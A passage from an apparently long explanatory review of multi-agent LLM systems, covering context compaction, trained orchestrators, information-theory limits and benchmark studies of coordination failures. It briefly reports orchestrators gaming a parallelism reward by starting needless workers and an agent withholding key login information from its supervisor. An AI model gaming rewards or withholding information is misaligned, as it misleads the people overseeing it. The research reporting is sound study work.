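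Suppose one agent with a context window of 200,000 tokens researches the five cities in turn, using 40,000 tokens on each. All five would fill the window and leave no room for the answer, so the agent summarizes after the third city and continues with a nearly empty context. It has the first three cities' documents in context together, and later those of the last two. That covers four of the ten possible pairs of cities, compared with none for five separate workers. For the other six pairs, the agent depends on its summary, much as an orchestrator depends on reports.

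The agent has an advantage over an orchestrator, because it has read everything itself and can remember to check an old document again. But it must decide what to keep before it has read about the remaining cities. The ticket machines in the first city seem unimportant until the agent reads about those in the fourth. If it summarizes several times, each new summary can include earlier details only if they were in the last one, unless the agent goes back to its files.

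Better compaction weakens one argument for using several agents. Anthropic says compaction already lets single agents maintain an effective memory over much longer tasks. But separate contexts still save computer memory. Epoch AI points out that an agent that does five independent subtasks in a row still has the first four in its KV cache when it reaches the fifth.

### Teaching an orchestrator to delegate

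In Anthropic's research system, engineers wrote much of the division of labor into the orchestrator's instructions. These assigned one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to a simple factual question, two to four workers to a comparison, and more than ten workers to complex research. The rules corrected mistakes in early versions, which, according to the company's account quoted by Willison, started 50 workers for simple queries and let agents distract each other with too many updates.

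Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that such rules would not last. Users once improved a model's answers by telling it to think step by step, and developers later trained models to do so without being told. Epoch AI expected the same to happen with delegation. An agent that has started on a task knows more about it than an engineer who wrote general rules beforehand, so it should be better able to decide how many workers to start and what each should do. Epoch AI thought major labs might announce models trained to coordinate within a year or two.

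Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. The model has a mode called Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator can start up to 100 workers. Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which it attempted many tasks and the decisions that led to good results became more likely. The workers didn't learn during this process. If they had, a better answer could have come from either a better division of the task or better workers, and it would have been hard to determine which to reinforce.

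An orchestrator that has not yet learned to delegate tends to do everything itself. Moonshot therefore initially added a reward for running workers in parallel. It later phased the reward out because an orchestrator could otherwise earn it by starting workers it didn't need.

Moonshot also measured the length of a run by its slowest path. Suppose the orchestrator takes 4 steps and five workers take 9, 10, 11, 12 and 30. The run counts as 34 steps, because the workers run at the same time and the orchestrator waits for the slowest. One agent doing the same steps in sequence would take 76. Dividing the 30-step task equally between two workers would cut the run to 19 steps, while dividing any other task would save nothing. The measure therefore favors an orchestrator that finds the task delaying the run.

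An engineer using a prompted orchestrator has to anticipate when delegation will help, whereas a trained orchestrator learns this from the results of its own attempts and may also learn to write better briefs. But Kimi's workers still return selected results as text, so training the orchestrator doesn't increase the channel's capacity. The orchestrator would probably learn to ask about coincidences between cities only if some of its training tasks depended on them.

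### The search of DNA databases

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a large group of agents had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic's team gave Claude Mythos 5 a single brief, which was to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed it. Agents opened new tasks as they worked.

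The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens, about 227,000 per session. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work with them, and sent 19 reports to human reviewers.

An agent made the discovery while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, where it noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the scientific literature before filing a report. The repeats resembled those of CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. The agent could follow this up because it had the raw data in its context and was free to pursue something unexpected. If its task had been only to score the enzyme, the repeats might have gone unreported, as the ticket machines did.

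People disagree about how independent the search was. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude had "only high-level direction from our scientists". In *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026), the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre says that he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude.

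Mestre said his team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with the model and that the new finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The agents could have used that research only if it had reached them through the model's training or text in their contexts.

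The agents received no human input during the 21.5 hours, but people had guided them beforehand by choosing the database and writing the brief. Although short, the brief narrowed the search from 1.9 billion protein clusters to about 200,000 by naming one kind of enzyme.

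## How much does splitting a task among agents cost?

Text looks like a very narrow channel compared with those inside a model. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. If the model's internal state for each token is a list of 12,288 numbers of 16 bits each, that state takes up 196,608 bits, more than 11,500 times as many. *Beyond tokens* (2026) lists some of what is lost when a model turns an internal state into one token, including the other tokens it could have produced, their relative probabilities and the model's uncertainty.

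The figure of 196,608 bits is the size of the vector's storage, and much of what it holds may have no effect on what the model does next, so a text message may lose less than 99.99 percent of the useful information. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) therefore counts only the numbers in the vector that can usefully vary and the values that remain distinguishable. If 500 numbers can each take four such values, the vector carries 1,000 bits, or about as much as 59 tokens. These figures are only an illustration, and a vector can hold much more. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), researchers trained a vector until a language model could reproduce a long text from it. To measure the vector's contribution, they subtracted the tokens that the model would have predicted correctly anyway. An ordinary internal state probably contains less usable information than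 this specially trained vector.

The receiver may also need very little information. A 64-token message can carry about 1,100 bits, according to *StateBridge* (2026). In one memory task in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), an agent had to remember between 110 and 281 bits in total, which would in theory fit in 7 to 17 tokens. In practice, the shortest natural-language notes that the model could read reliably used about 20 tokens per item. A compact code used about half as many, but the model made more mistakes reading it.

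Giving an agent more text can lower its performance. *The Latent Bridge* (2026) describes video game systems in which a slow model advises a fast one. The fast model scored lower when it received several recent messages instead of only the latest, because the older messages described situations that had already passed.

### What an identical copy can recompute

A model's internal states depend only on its weights and the tokens in its context. If a worker sends its full transcript to a copy of itself, the copy can compute the same internal states, including keys and values, apart from small rounding differences, even though each token carries at most 17 bits. It can also recompute the probabilities of the tokens that the worker didn't choose.

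An identical copy of a worker can recompute the worker's internal states from a transcript only if the transcript includes the worker's instructions, the documents it read and all its reasoning, in the original order. A different model would compute different states from the same text. A summary isn't enough, because even an identical copy can't reconstruct a document that the summary leaves out. When copies work together, they therefore lose information mainly because they select and summarize, not because text is a poor medium for internal states.

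An orchestrator could receive every transcript, but this soon becomes impractical. In the bus example, the five transcripts would fill the orchestrator's context window, and it would have to process everything the workers had already processed. Sending the KV cache instead of the text would avoid this repeated processing, but the cache would still take up memory and the orchestrator would still have a very long context.

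### Why one agent should do at least as well

If one agent could have all the information in its context and use it perfectly, dividing the work could never improve the best possible answer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, derive this from the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. It uses mutual information, written I(Y; C), which measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Their argument has four steps:

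1. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that a group of agents would write from that context.
2. The messages depend on the answer only through the context. Someone who already knows C therefore learns nothing more about Y from M.
3. Processing information can't create more of it, so I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).
4. The lowest possible error rate for an agent with C is therefore no higher than for one with only M.

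The last step holds because an agent with all the original documents can imitate the orchestrator. Suppose the orchestrator reads five reports and gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. The single agent could write the same five reports and answer from them alone, exactly as the orchestrator does, so it would also be right 70 percent of the time. It could also use the documents directly if that worked better, so its best possible score is at least 70 percent.

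The two scores can be equal if the reports keep everything relevant. Otherwise, the difference is the kind of loss that team theory measures by comparing a team with a decision-maker who knows everything.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves a related result for agents that all start with the same context. Their messages add no information about the answer, however long they talk. Communication can add information only if the agents hold different evidence, share it, and interpret it correctly.

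The same paper gives an example of why sharing the right evidence can be hard. In everyday terms, three agents each see one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the tosses doesn't help answer it, but knowing all three settles it. An agent that reports only facts that seem informative by themselves would leave out its toss, much as the workers left out the ticket machines.

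### When the argument does not apply

The imitation proof assumes that a single agent can have all the information. If the documents exceed the context window, no agent has C, and the choice is between a group's messages and one agent's summaries. Agents that use tools also find new material as they work. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes a critic that finds an error in a schedule by rechecking the same records from a specialist that retrieves a missing record. Only the specialist adds evidence. Five workers might find documents that one agent would never have opened, and the inequality doesn't rule out that they would then produce a better answer.

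The proof also puts no limit on computation. Real models often do better when they spend more time on the same text, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that communication is one way to spend that time. Workers can also run in parallel, which helps if the user needs an answer quickly.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that the agent uses its context well. Tran and Kiela write C̃ for the part of the context that a model can effectively use. The inequality guarantees that C is at least as informative as M, but not that C̃ is. A good set of messages can therefore be more useful than a long context that confuses the model. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) finds that errors from this confusion can grow faster than the length of the input. Dividing the input reduces these errors but causes others when the parts depend on each other or when an agent combines the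 results badly.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate when the exchange is worthwhile. In the simplest version of their model, a task has L steps, and each adds k tokens to the context. Every token in the context lowers the reliability of the next step by a small amount λ. A fresh agent avoids most of this loss, but each handoff costs an amount h and adds a summary of s tokens. Starting a fresh agent at every step is better than using one agent when

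L > 2(h + λs)/(λk).

Suppose each step adds 400 tokens, a summary has 300, λ is 0.000005 and h is 0.02, so a handoff lowers the chance of success by about 2 percent. The right-hand side is then 21.5, so one agent does better up to 21 steps and the chain does better from 22. If a longer context didn't reduce reliability, the single agent would always do at least as well as the chain.

They tested the trade-off by having the model gpt-oss-20b keep the running balance of a ledger. Some transactions cancelled or released earlier ones and identified them only by number, so the model needed information from several steps back. In one system, a single agent handled every transaction. In the other, a new agent took over after every five transactions and started from a note of about 200 tokens. Each system worked through the same 100 ledgers at each length:

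| Transactions in ledger | Single agent, correct final balance | Chain of agents, correct final balance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent got 2.7 percent of its steps wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens and 71 percent when it was above 36,000. Rereading also gave it more input to process. On the longest ledgers, each system wrote about 10,000 tokens, but the single agent processed 2 million tokens of input per ledger and the chain processed 0.2 million.

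The model's measured error rate and the measured loss from each handoff suggested that the chain would start to do better at about ten transactions. Anchan and Sen tested no ledgers with fewer than 20, so they confirmed that the chain does better on long ledgers but not where its advantage begins. They also used a small model and set it to reason only briefly. In an earlier trial with the same model, 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text barely affected its arithmetic, but it left out the required answer line in about a quarter of its responses. The harm from a long context therefore depends on what the model is asked to do.

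The ledger result doesn't necessarily show that a group is better, either, because a single agent could do the same thing as the chain by writing itself a note every five transactions and then clearing its context. Much of the benefit that engineers attribute to extra agents may come from managing context well.

### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela also tested their prediction on questions that require several linked facts, such as where the director of a certain film went to school. They used a set called FRAMES and the questions in another set, MuSiQue, that need four steps. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single agent and each group had the same cap on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while reasoning, not counting prompts and final answers. There were six caps, from 100 to 10,000. The table gives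 the average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions at three of them:

| Design | How it works | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent has the whole budget | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential | A planner lists steps, and each worker receives the earlier workers' results | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Subtask-parallel | Workers solve separate parts at the same time | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
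| Parallel roles | Two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the question | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | Two agents answer and then criticize each other | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble | Several agents answer separately, and a judge picks one answer | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, most of the groups did better than the single agent, but Tran and Kiela point out that this is too little for useful reasoning. The single agent had the highest average from 500 tokens up. With 10,000 tokens, three of the group designs came within a percentage point of it.

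Those groups needed many more thinking tokens to match the single agent's accuracy. The experiment gave both the same cap on thinking tokens, but the single agent often stopped early. With a cap of 10,000, the Qwen model answered 26.3 percent of the FRAMES questions correctly both as a single agent and as an ensemble, but the single agent used about 1,300 thinking tokens per question and the ensemble about 5,600. The comparison is less clear for Gemini because its reported token counts were unreliable. In one case, the reported count was 1,687 thinking tokens, but the visible reasoning contained only about 359.

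Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the main exception to the pattern. With a cap of 5,000 tokens on MuSiQue, debate scored 47.0 percent and the ordinary single agent 41.9. But a single agent told to compare several interpretations before answering scored 45.5, so most of the gain didn't require a second agent.

The experiment tests how well agents divide reasoning, but it provides little evidence about dividing documents. The prompts gave every worker the whole question and contained no source documents, so no agent had evidence that the others lacked. Experiments on the collaboration tax test the effects of dividing information more directly, because each agent has only part of it.

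An analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash's mistakes suggests that lost messages were only part of the problem. The single agent correctly answered 124 MuSiQue questions that the sequential group got wrong, and the group correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. In 23 of the 124 cases, the group's reasoning contained the correct answer but its final response didn't. In the other 101, the correct answer never appeared in the reasoning. The group tended to explore more people and places and drift away from the question. Details missing from earlier messages could have caused some of that drift, but the analysis can't show how often.

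Tran and Kiela then made the context harder to use. They capped the Qwen model's reasoning at 1,000 tokens and damaged the reasoning text before the model answered. When they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still scored higher than the sequential group, 24.3 percent to 21.7. At 70 percent, the group scored higher, 22.5 percent to 20.0. Masking tokens gave a similar but weaker result. When they deleted words, the single agent was slightly ahead even at the highest level of deletion, and it stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences.

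The reversal fits the theory, but the damage may instead have removed most of the benefit of reasoning, which had helped the single agent more. With only 100 thinking tokens and no damage, the same model scored 20.0 percent as a single agent and 22.0 percent as a sequential group, almost the same as with 70 percent random tokens. The reversal may therefore not show that a group copes better with long or confusing documents.

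The choice of baseline also matters in other studies, because multi-agent systems call a model many times and so have an advantage over a single agent that answers once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's review of nine studies includes results from Choi and colleagues that separate the effect of extra answers from the effect of discussion. A single answer was correct 67.0 percent of the time on average. A majority vote on five agents' first answers scored 74.7 percent, but a debate among the five scored 71.5 percent, so the discussion removed part of the gain from the extra answers. Across the nine studies, groups of agents scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines that took several samples or had a matched budget.

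### Five designs on six kinds of task

These studies mostly used questions that a model can answer without acting on anything. Kim and colleagues tested agents that had to use tools over several steps. The latest version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a design and one of six benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Besides a single agent, there were four group designs:

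- **Independent** agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralized** groups had an orchestrator and workers.
- **Decentralized** groups discussed the task as peers.
- **Hybrid** groups had an orchestrator but also let workers talk to each other.

The table shows the single agent's average score and how much higher or lower the best and worst group designs scored, as a percentage of that score:

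| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group design | Worst group design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
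| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The 80.8 percent gain on financial analysis was a rise in the average score from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. One agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, without waiting for each other. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A centralized group split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents. Separate agents for the recipe and the inventory were unnecessary because the recipe was easy to look up and every agent could see the inventory.

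It is harder to tell how much of the gain on the financial task came from splitting it. Kim and colleagues report that all designs used the same average number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that centralized groups took 27.7 turns on average and single agents took 7.2. Their settings allowed a single agent ten iterations and a decentralized group 27 across its three agents. The groups may therefore have done more work in total, even if the researchers intended the budgets to be equal.

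Kim and colleagues estimated error amplification, a measure of how much extra work coordination failures caused, from the tokens in records of the agents' work. With a single agent set at 1, they give 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized groups. These figures don't measure how many tasks failed. Independent agents had an average success rate of 37.0 percent, compared with 46.6 percent for a single agent, so they failed about 1.2 times as often. Centralized groups succeeded 46.3 percent of the time, almost the same rate as a single agent. An orchestrator can catch mistakes by checking its workers' results, but the independent design had no such check and no vote.

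### What the 45 percent threshold means

The study's best-known rule is that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. Kim and colleagues obtained it from a statistical model that predicts a system's score from 19 terms. If P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average, the predicted benefit of adding agents is proportional to

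0.040 − 0.236P.

This is zero when P is about 0.17, which they convert to a score of roughly 45 percent. The first number is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number were exact, the threshold could lie from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The 260 results also come from only six benchmarks, so treating them as separate evidence is a problem. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term behind the threshold was no longer statistically significant. The single agent's score remained a significant predictor, which they present as support for the rule, but this mainly shows that groups also do better on tasks where single agents score well. A related term that remained significant gives the rule some support, because it suggests that designs with high error amplification do relatively worse on such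 tasks.

The rule matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line tasks. But each score came from only 20 tasks and was uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. If a single agent happened to do well on those 20 tasks, the groups would look worse even if they were equally good. The averages in the table also show that the rule is of limited use to an engineer. Single agents had nearly the same average scores in financial analysis and command-line work, but the best group improved on them by 80.8 percent in financial analysis and 1.7 percent in command-line work.

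It is still reasonable to expect smaller gains when a single agent is already good. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes a simple model of discussion in which each round corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Suppose a round corrects 20 percent of the wrong answers and spoils 10 percent of the right ones. Agents that start at 50 percent accuracy rise to 55, but agents that start at 80 fall to 76, because they have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose. At these rates, discussion helps only agents that start below 67 percent. Different rates would move that threshold, so there is no reason for it to be 45 percent on every task.

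The full statistical model explains about 37 percent of the variation in scores it had not seen (a cross-validated R-squared of 0.373). A version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. Adding the coordination measures and their interactions increases the number of parameters from 4 to 20 but raises R-squared by only 0.013. Each coordination measure also has just one value per design, so the data can't easily separate the effect of error amplification, for example, from the effects of the design's other features.

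Kim and colleagues report that their predictive model was better at choosing a design than at predicting its exact score. It picked the best of the five designs in 87 percent of held-out cases, compared with 20 percent for a random choice. But when they tested it on web research with three newer AI models, it picked the hybrid design each time, and a centralized or decentralized group did better each time. The predictive model is therefore more reliable for the systems in the study than for new ones.

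### Which tasks gain from division

The clearest sign that a task will suit a group is that workers can finish their parts without waiting for each other's results. Financial analysis and planning scored 0.407 and 0.419 on Kim and colleagues' scale of task complexity, yet groups did better on financial analysis and worse on planning. The researchers also adjusted the scale to fit the observed results, so it can't independently predict which tasks suit a group. An engineer can instead check in advance which steps need the output of earlier ones, although this is harder for research questions like the one about bus ridership.

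Splitting a task also helps when a large amount of material makes a single agent unreliable. Anchan and Sen discuss a task from Jwalapuram and colleagues in which a model has to follow several investors' transactions through long tables of prices. When an expert designed a system with separate agents for each investor, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5 and the cost rose from $478 to $555. Multi-agent designs not made for the task gained at most 6.6 points and cost two to five times as much as the baseline. The expert's design hardly helped the older GPT-4o, which went from 22.1 to 22.6, because a shorter context is of little use to a model that can't do the individual calculations.

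A task whose steps depend on each other can still be divided among agents if each handoff contains everything the next agent needs. Meyerson and colleagues used separate agents for each of about a million moves in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and finished without an error. Each agent received the exact position of every disk, which is all it needed to choose the best next move. Several agents voted on each move to remove occasional mistakes. By contrast, if each handoff reduced the chance of success by 1 percent, only about 37 percent of runs would succeed after 100 handoffs, even if the agents made no mistakes.

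## Where does coordination between agents break down?

A low score shows that a group of agents failed, but not where the work went wrong. In the bus example, the orchestrator might never learn about the new ticket machines because the workers' reports are too short to mention them. It might also not ask about equipment, disbelieve the one worker who mentions it, or read about both purchases and fail to connect them. Longer reports would solve only some of these problems.

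### Fourteen types of failure

Researchers look for the point of failure in traces, the full records of what agents wrote and did. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues used traces to build MAST, the best-known catalogue of these failures. Annotators described what went wrong in about 150 traces without a preset list of failure types, grouped similar descriptions, and continued until further traces revealed no new types of failure. Several annotators then labelled the same traces independently and revised the definitions until they mostly agreed. A language model applied the finished definitions to a larger collection of 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems.

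The table gives each type's share of all the failures they recorded:

| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| System design, 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing earlier parts of the conversation (2.8%), stepping outside an assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents, 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting away from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
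| Checking the result, 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking only partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In one example of withheld information, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent had read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask why the login kept failing and eventually gave up on the task.

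Such cases are rare in MAST, where withholding information, not asking, and ignoring another agent's input together make up less than 10 percent of failures. However, omissions are hard to spot. Someone reading the traces in the bus example would see two reasonable reports and would have to compare the workers' sources to notice that anything was missing.

The group called misalignment between agents also covers more than communication. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) examined 242 traces with at least one failure from this group, after excluding 258 others in which an agent's only partner was a program that ran its code. They looked for cases where one agent clearly overlooked what another knew, believed or was supposed to do, and where the trace showed what the first agent should have done instead. Only 39 traces qualified. This count may be too low because they rejected cases with several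 plausible readings, but it suggests that many of these failures have little to do with what one agent told another.

MAST also can't show that working in a group caused a failure. An agent working alone can also repeat a step or stop too early, and the percentages include no single-agent baseline. The models were also old, including GPT-4o from 2024 and CodeLlama from 2023. Cemri and colleagues expect that better models alone won't remove these failures, but failures in older models can't confirm this.

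Comparing failed debates with successful ones helps show which mistakes matter. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents, mostly small open models, that debated questions over several rounds. The sample included 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer and 500 with a right one. Reasoning errors appeared in 35 percent of both kinds. But the agents agreed too early in 71 percent of the failed debates and 20 percent of the successful ones, and they kept a wrong reading of the question in 60 percent of the failed debates and 8 percent of the successful ones. Some of this difference comes from how the mistakes are defined, since a group that never corrects its misreading will usually answer wrongly.

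The debates corrected some mistakes. When most agents began with a wrong answer, the group reached the right one about a third of the time. When most began with the right answer, the group abandoned it about a tenth of the time. But agents in a correct minority changed the group's answer in only 5.8 percent of debates and failed to change it in 13.5 percent.

### Two agents with half the facts each

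*The Collaboration Tax* includes the single-agent baseline that MAST lacks. It defines the cost of working as a pair as

tax = S₁ − S₂,

where S₁ is the average score of one agent that has the whole problem. S₂ is the average score of two copies of the same model that each have part of it and exchange messages. Scores run from 0 to 1, with credit for partly correct answers. The single agent could review its answer once, so that the pair wouldn't gain merely from having a second look. The study used 32 small puzzles and 11 models, with 50 attempts by each model at each puzzle.

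In one puzzle, two agents must find a route through a seven-by-seven floor plan. One agent sees the left-hand columns and the starting point, and the other sees the right-hand columns and the goal. In a run with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first agent asked where the goal was and what the right half looked like. In a single message, its partner drew a map of both halves, proposed a route and ended the conversation. The route went through a square that was marked as a wall on the map. The first agent could have noticed this, but it had no chance to reply.

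The agents had enough bandwidth to share this whole puzzle. A floor plan with 49 squares fits easily into one message, and they could exchange up to 50 messages. If they had started by writing out everything they saw, each agent would have had the whole problem.

The study also tested whether merging two partial views is difficult in itself. In this condition, one agent received both views, exactly as the two members of a pair would have seen them, and had to put them together alone. The table shows average scores across the 11 models:

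| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and maps | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relationships, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Schedules and logic puzzles | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

For routes and maps, the tax is 0.322. Merging the views accounts for only 0.049 of this, and the other 0.273 appears when two agents have to work together to merge them. The models could combine the facts but often failed to do so in conversation.

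*The Collaboration Tax* divides a good conversation into four stages. Agents claim only what one of them can see (grounding), ask for information they lack (querying), and write down the combined facts (integration). The agent that receives an answer then works through it again before accepting it (re-derivation). About two thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two of these stages.

To test whether the missing stages caused the failures, the researchers added an instruction for each one to the agents' prompts. All four instructions together removed 38.3 percent of the tax. The researchers then left out one instruction at a time. A large drop in the last column below means that the missing instruction mattered:

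| Stage | A failure at this stage | Instruction | Tax removed without this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | An agent swapped rows and columns and reported walls that didn't exist | Give a source for every claim | 27.7% |
| Querying | Two agents took turns announcing clues and never asked for one | Ask your partner a specific question | 18.4% |
| Integration | Two agents agreed on a first move and stopped without merging their maps | List the combined facts before proposing an answer | 36.3% |
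| Re-derivation | An agent ended the conversation before its partner could check the route | Let your partner redo the work before you finish | 9.9% |

Each percentage is uncertain by about 13 to 15 points, so only the effect of re-derivation is clear. The instruction to give sources seemed to matter most for relationship puzzles, while the instruction to ask questions seemed to matter most for schedules and logic puzzles.

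The size of the improvement is less certain than these percentages suggest. The pairs' scores rose by an average of 0.079 in the main results, but by only 0.037, from 0.402 to 0.439, in a separate comparison over 31 of the puzzles. The instructions also made the agents write 43 percent more text, in slightly fewer turns. But changing a prompt can't give a model a new ability or increase the channel's capacity, so at least part of the tax must come from how the agents used the abilities and messages they already had.

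Stronger models lost less when they worked in pairs. GPT-5 fell from 0.994 alone to 0.932 in pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.945 to 0.869, while the weakest models lost about half of their single-agent score. On schedules and logic puzzles, Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone. The weaker models' losses are harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini scored only 0.575 alone, so its pairs probably made many ordinary reasoning mistakes as well as failing to coordinate.

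A strong agent could make up for much of a weak partner's poor performance. Two copies of the small model GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.352, while two GPT-5 agents scored 0.932. A mixed pair scored 0.756 when GPT-4.1 nano began the conversation and 0.706 when GPT-5 did.

### A hundred agents with a piece each

An agent working in a pair has only one partner to keep track of. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 2 to 100 agents on 30 computing tasks. Each agent held an equal share of the data, and every agent had to give the complete answer at the end. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, each agent needed to report only one figure. In the hardest, such as sorting all the numbers, every agent's data could affect the whole answer.

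The study used three open models. On average, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9 percent of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9 percent and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2 percent. For comparison, one agent received all the data. The results for GPT-OSS-120B were:

| Agents in the group | Easiest tasks: one agent | Easiest tasks: group | Hardest tasks: one agent | Hardest tasks: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
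| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The amount of data grew with the number of agents, so the single agent also did worse in the lower rows of the table. The groups still did worse than one agent in those rows, even though dividing the data should have helped most there.

The exact size of the loss is uncertain. With two agents, GPT-OSS-120B's group scores average about 62 percent across the three difficulty levels, but the paper's summary of results gives 34.4 percent. A run also counted as fully successful only if every agent gave the right answer, whereas a company usually needs only one person to know the total.

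The agents were good at working out whom to talk to. When 20 copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their figures to the same agent, although nobody had appointed a leader. When they had to sort numbers, they sent messages to almost everyone. These patterns suit the tasks, so most of the coordination failures must have come after the agents chose whom to talk to.

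Liu and colleagues classified the logs of 301 runs, 153 of which succeeded, to find where coordination broke down. In 112 runs, an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others. In one group of 100, an agent that had contacted only 28 others answered 208, when the correct answer was 114. In 90 runs, the agents didn't agree on an answer. In another group of 100, 86 agents settled on one number and the rest gave 11 different ones. In 86 runs, the agents had received all the data but still calculated the answer incorrectly. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

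Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are better at exchanging information than at combining it. They cite DeepSeek-V3.1's scores on the easiest tasks, which were 88.0 percent with credit for nearly correct answers but only 62.0 percent without it. This is weak evidence, because an agent that has received only 95 of 100 figures may also give a nearly correct total. The 86 runs with complete data are stronger evidence. Combining a hundred pieces is evidently harder than merging two halves of a floor plan, which a single agent did almost perfectly.

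Giving agents more access to shared information didn't help much either. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 40.4 percent of the time when agents broadcast their messages to everyone and 31.5 percent when they could read each other's files. Its agents also sent fewer messages per possible partner as groups grew, from an average of 2.8 in groups of two to 0.14 in groups of 100, so in the larger groups most agents never wrote to most of the others.

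### Asking, telling and believing

The agents in these puzzles knew that their partners had information they needed, but in ordinary work an agent often has to find this out. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organization and had its own private documents. Some scenarios involved conflicting interests, but the legal ones were cooperative. In those, a lead agent had to write a document with help from specialists it could look up in a directory.

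The wording of the task largely determined whether the lead agent contacted anyone. The lead agent asked for a specialist's documents if the task named them, but otherwise it often worked alone and filled the gaps as best it could. In one antitrust case, the finished document listed an expert's report as "not provided". The lead agent had never contacted the specialist who had the report. Lead agents also often finished before the specialists had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

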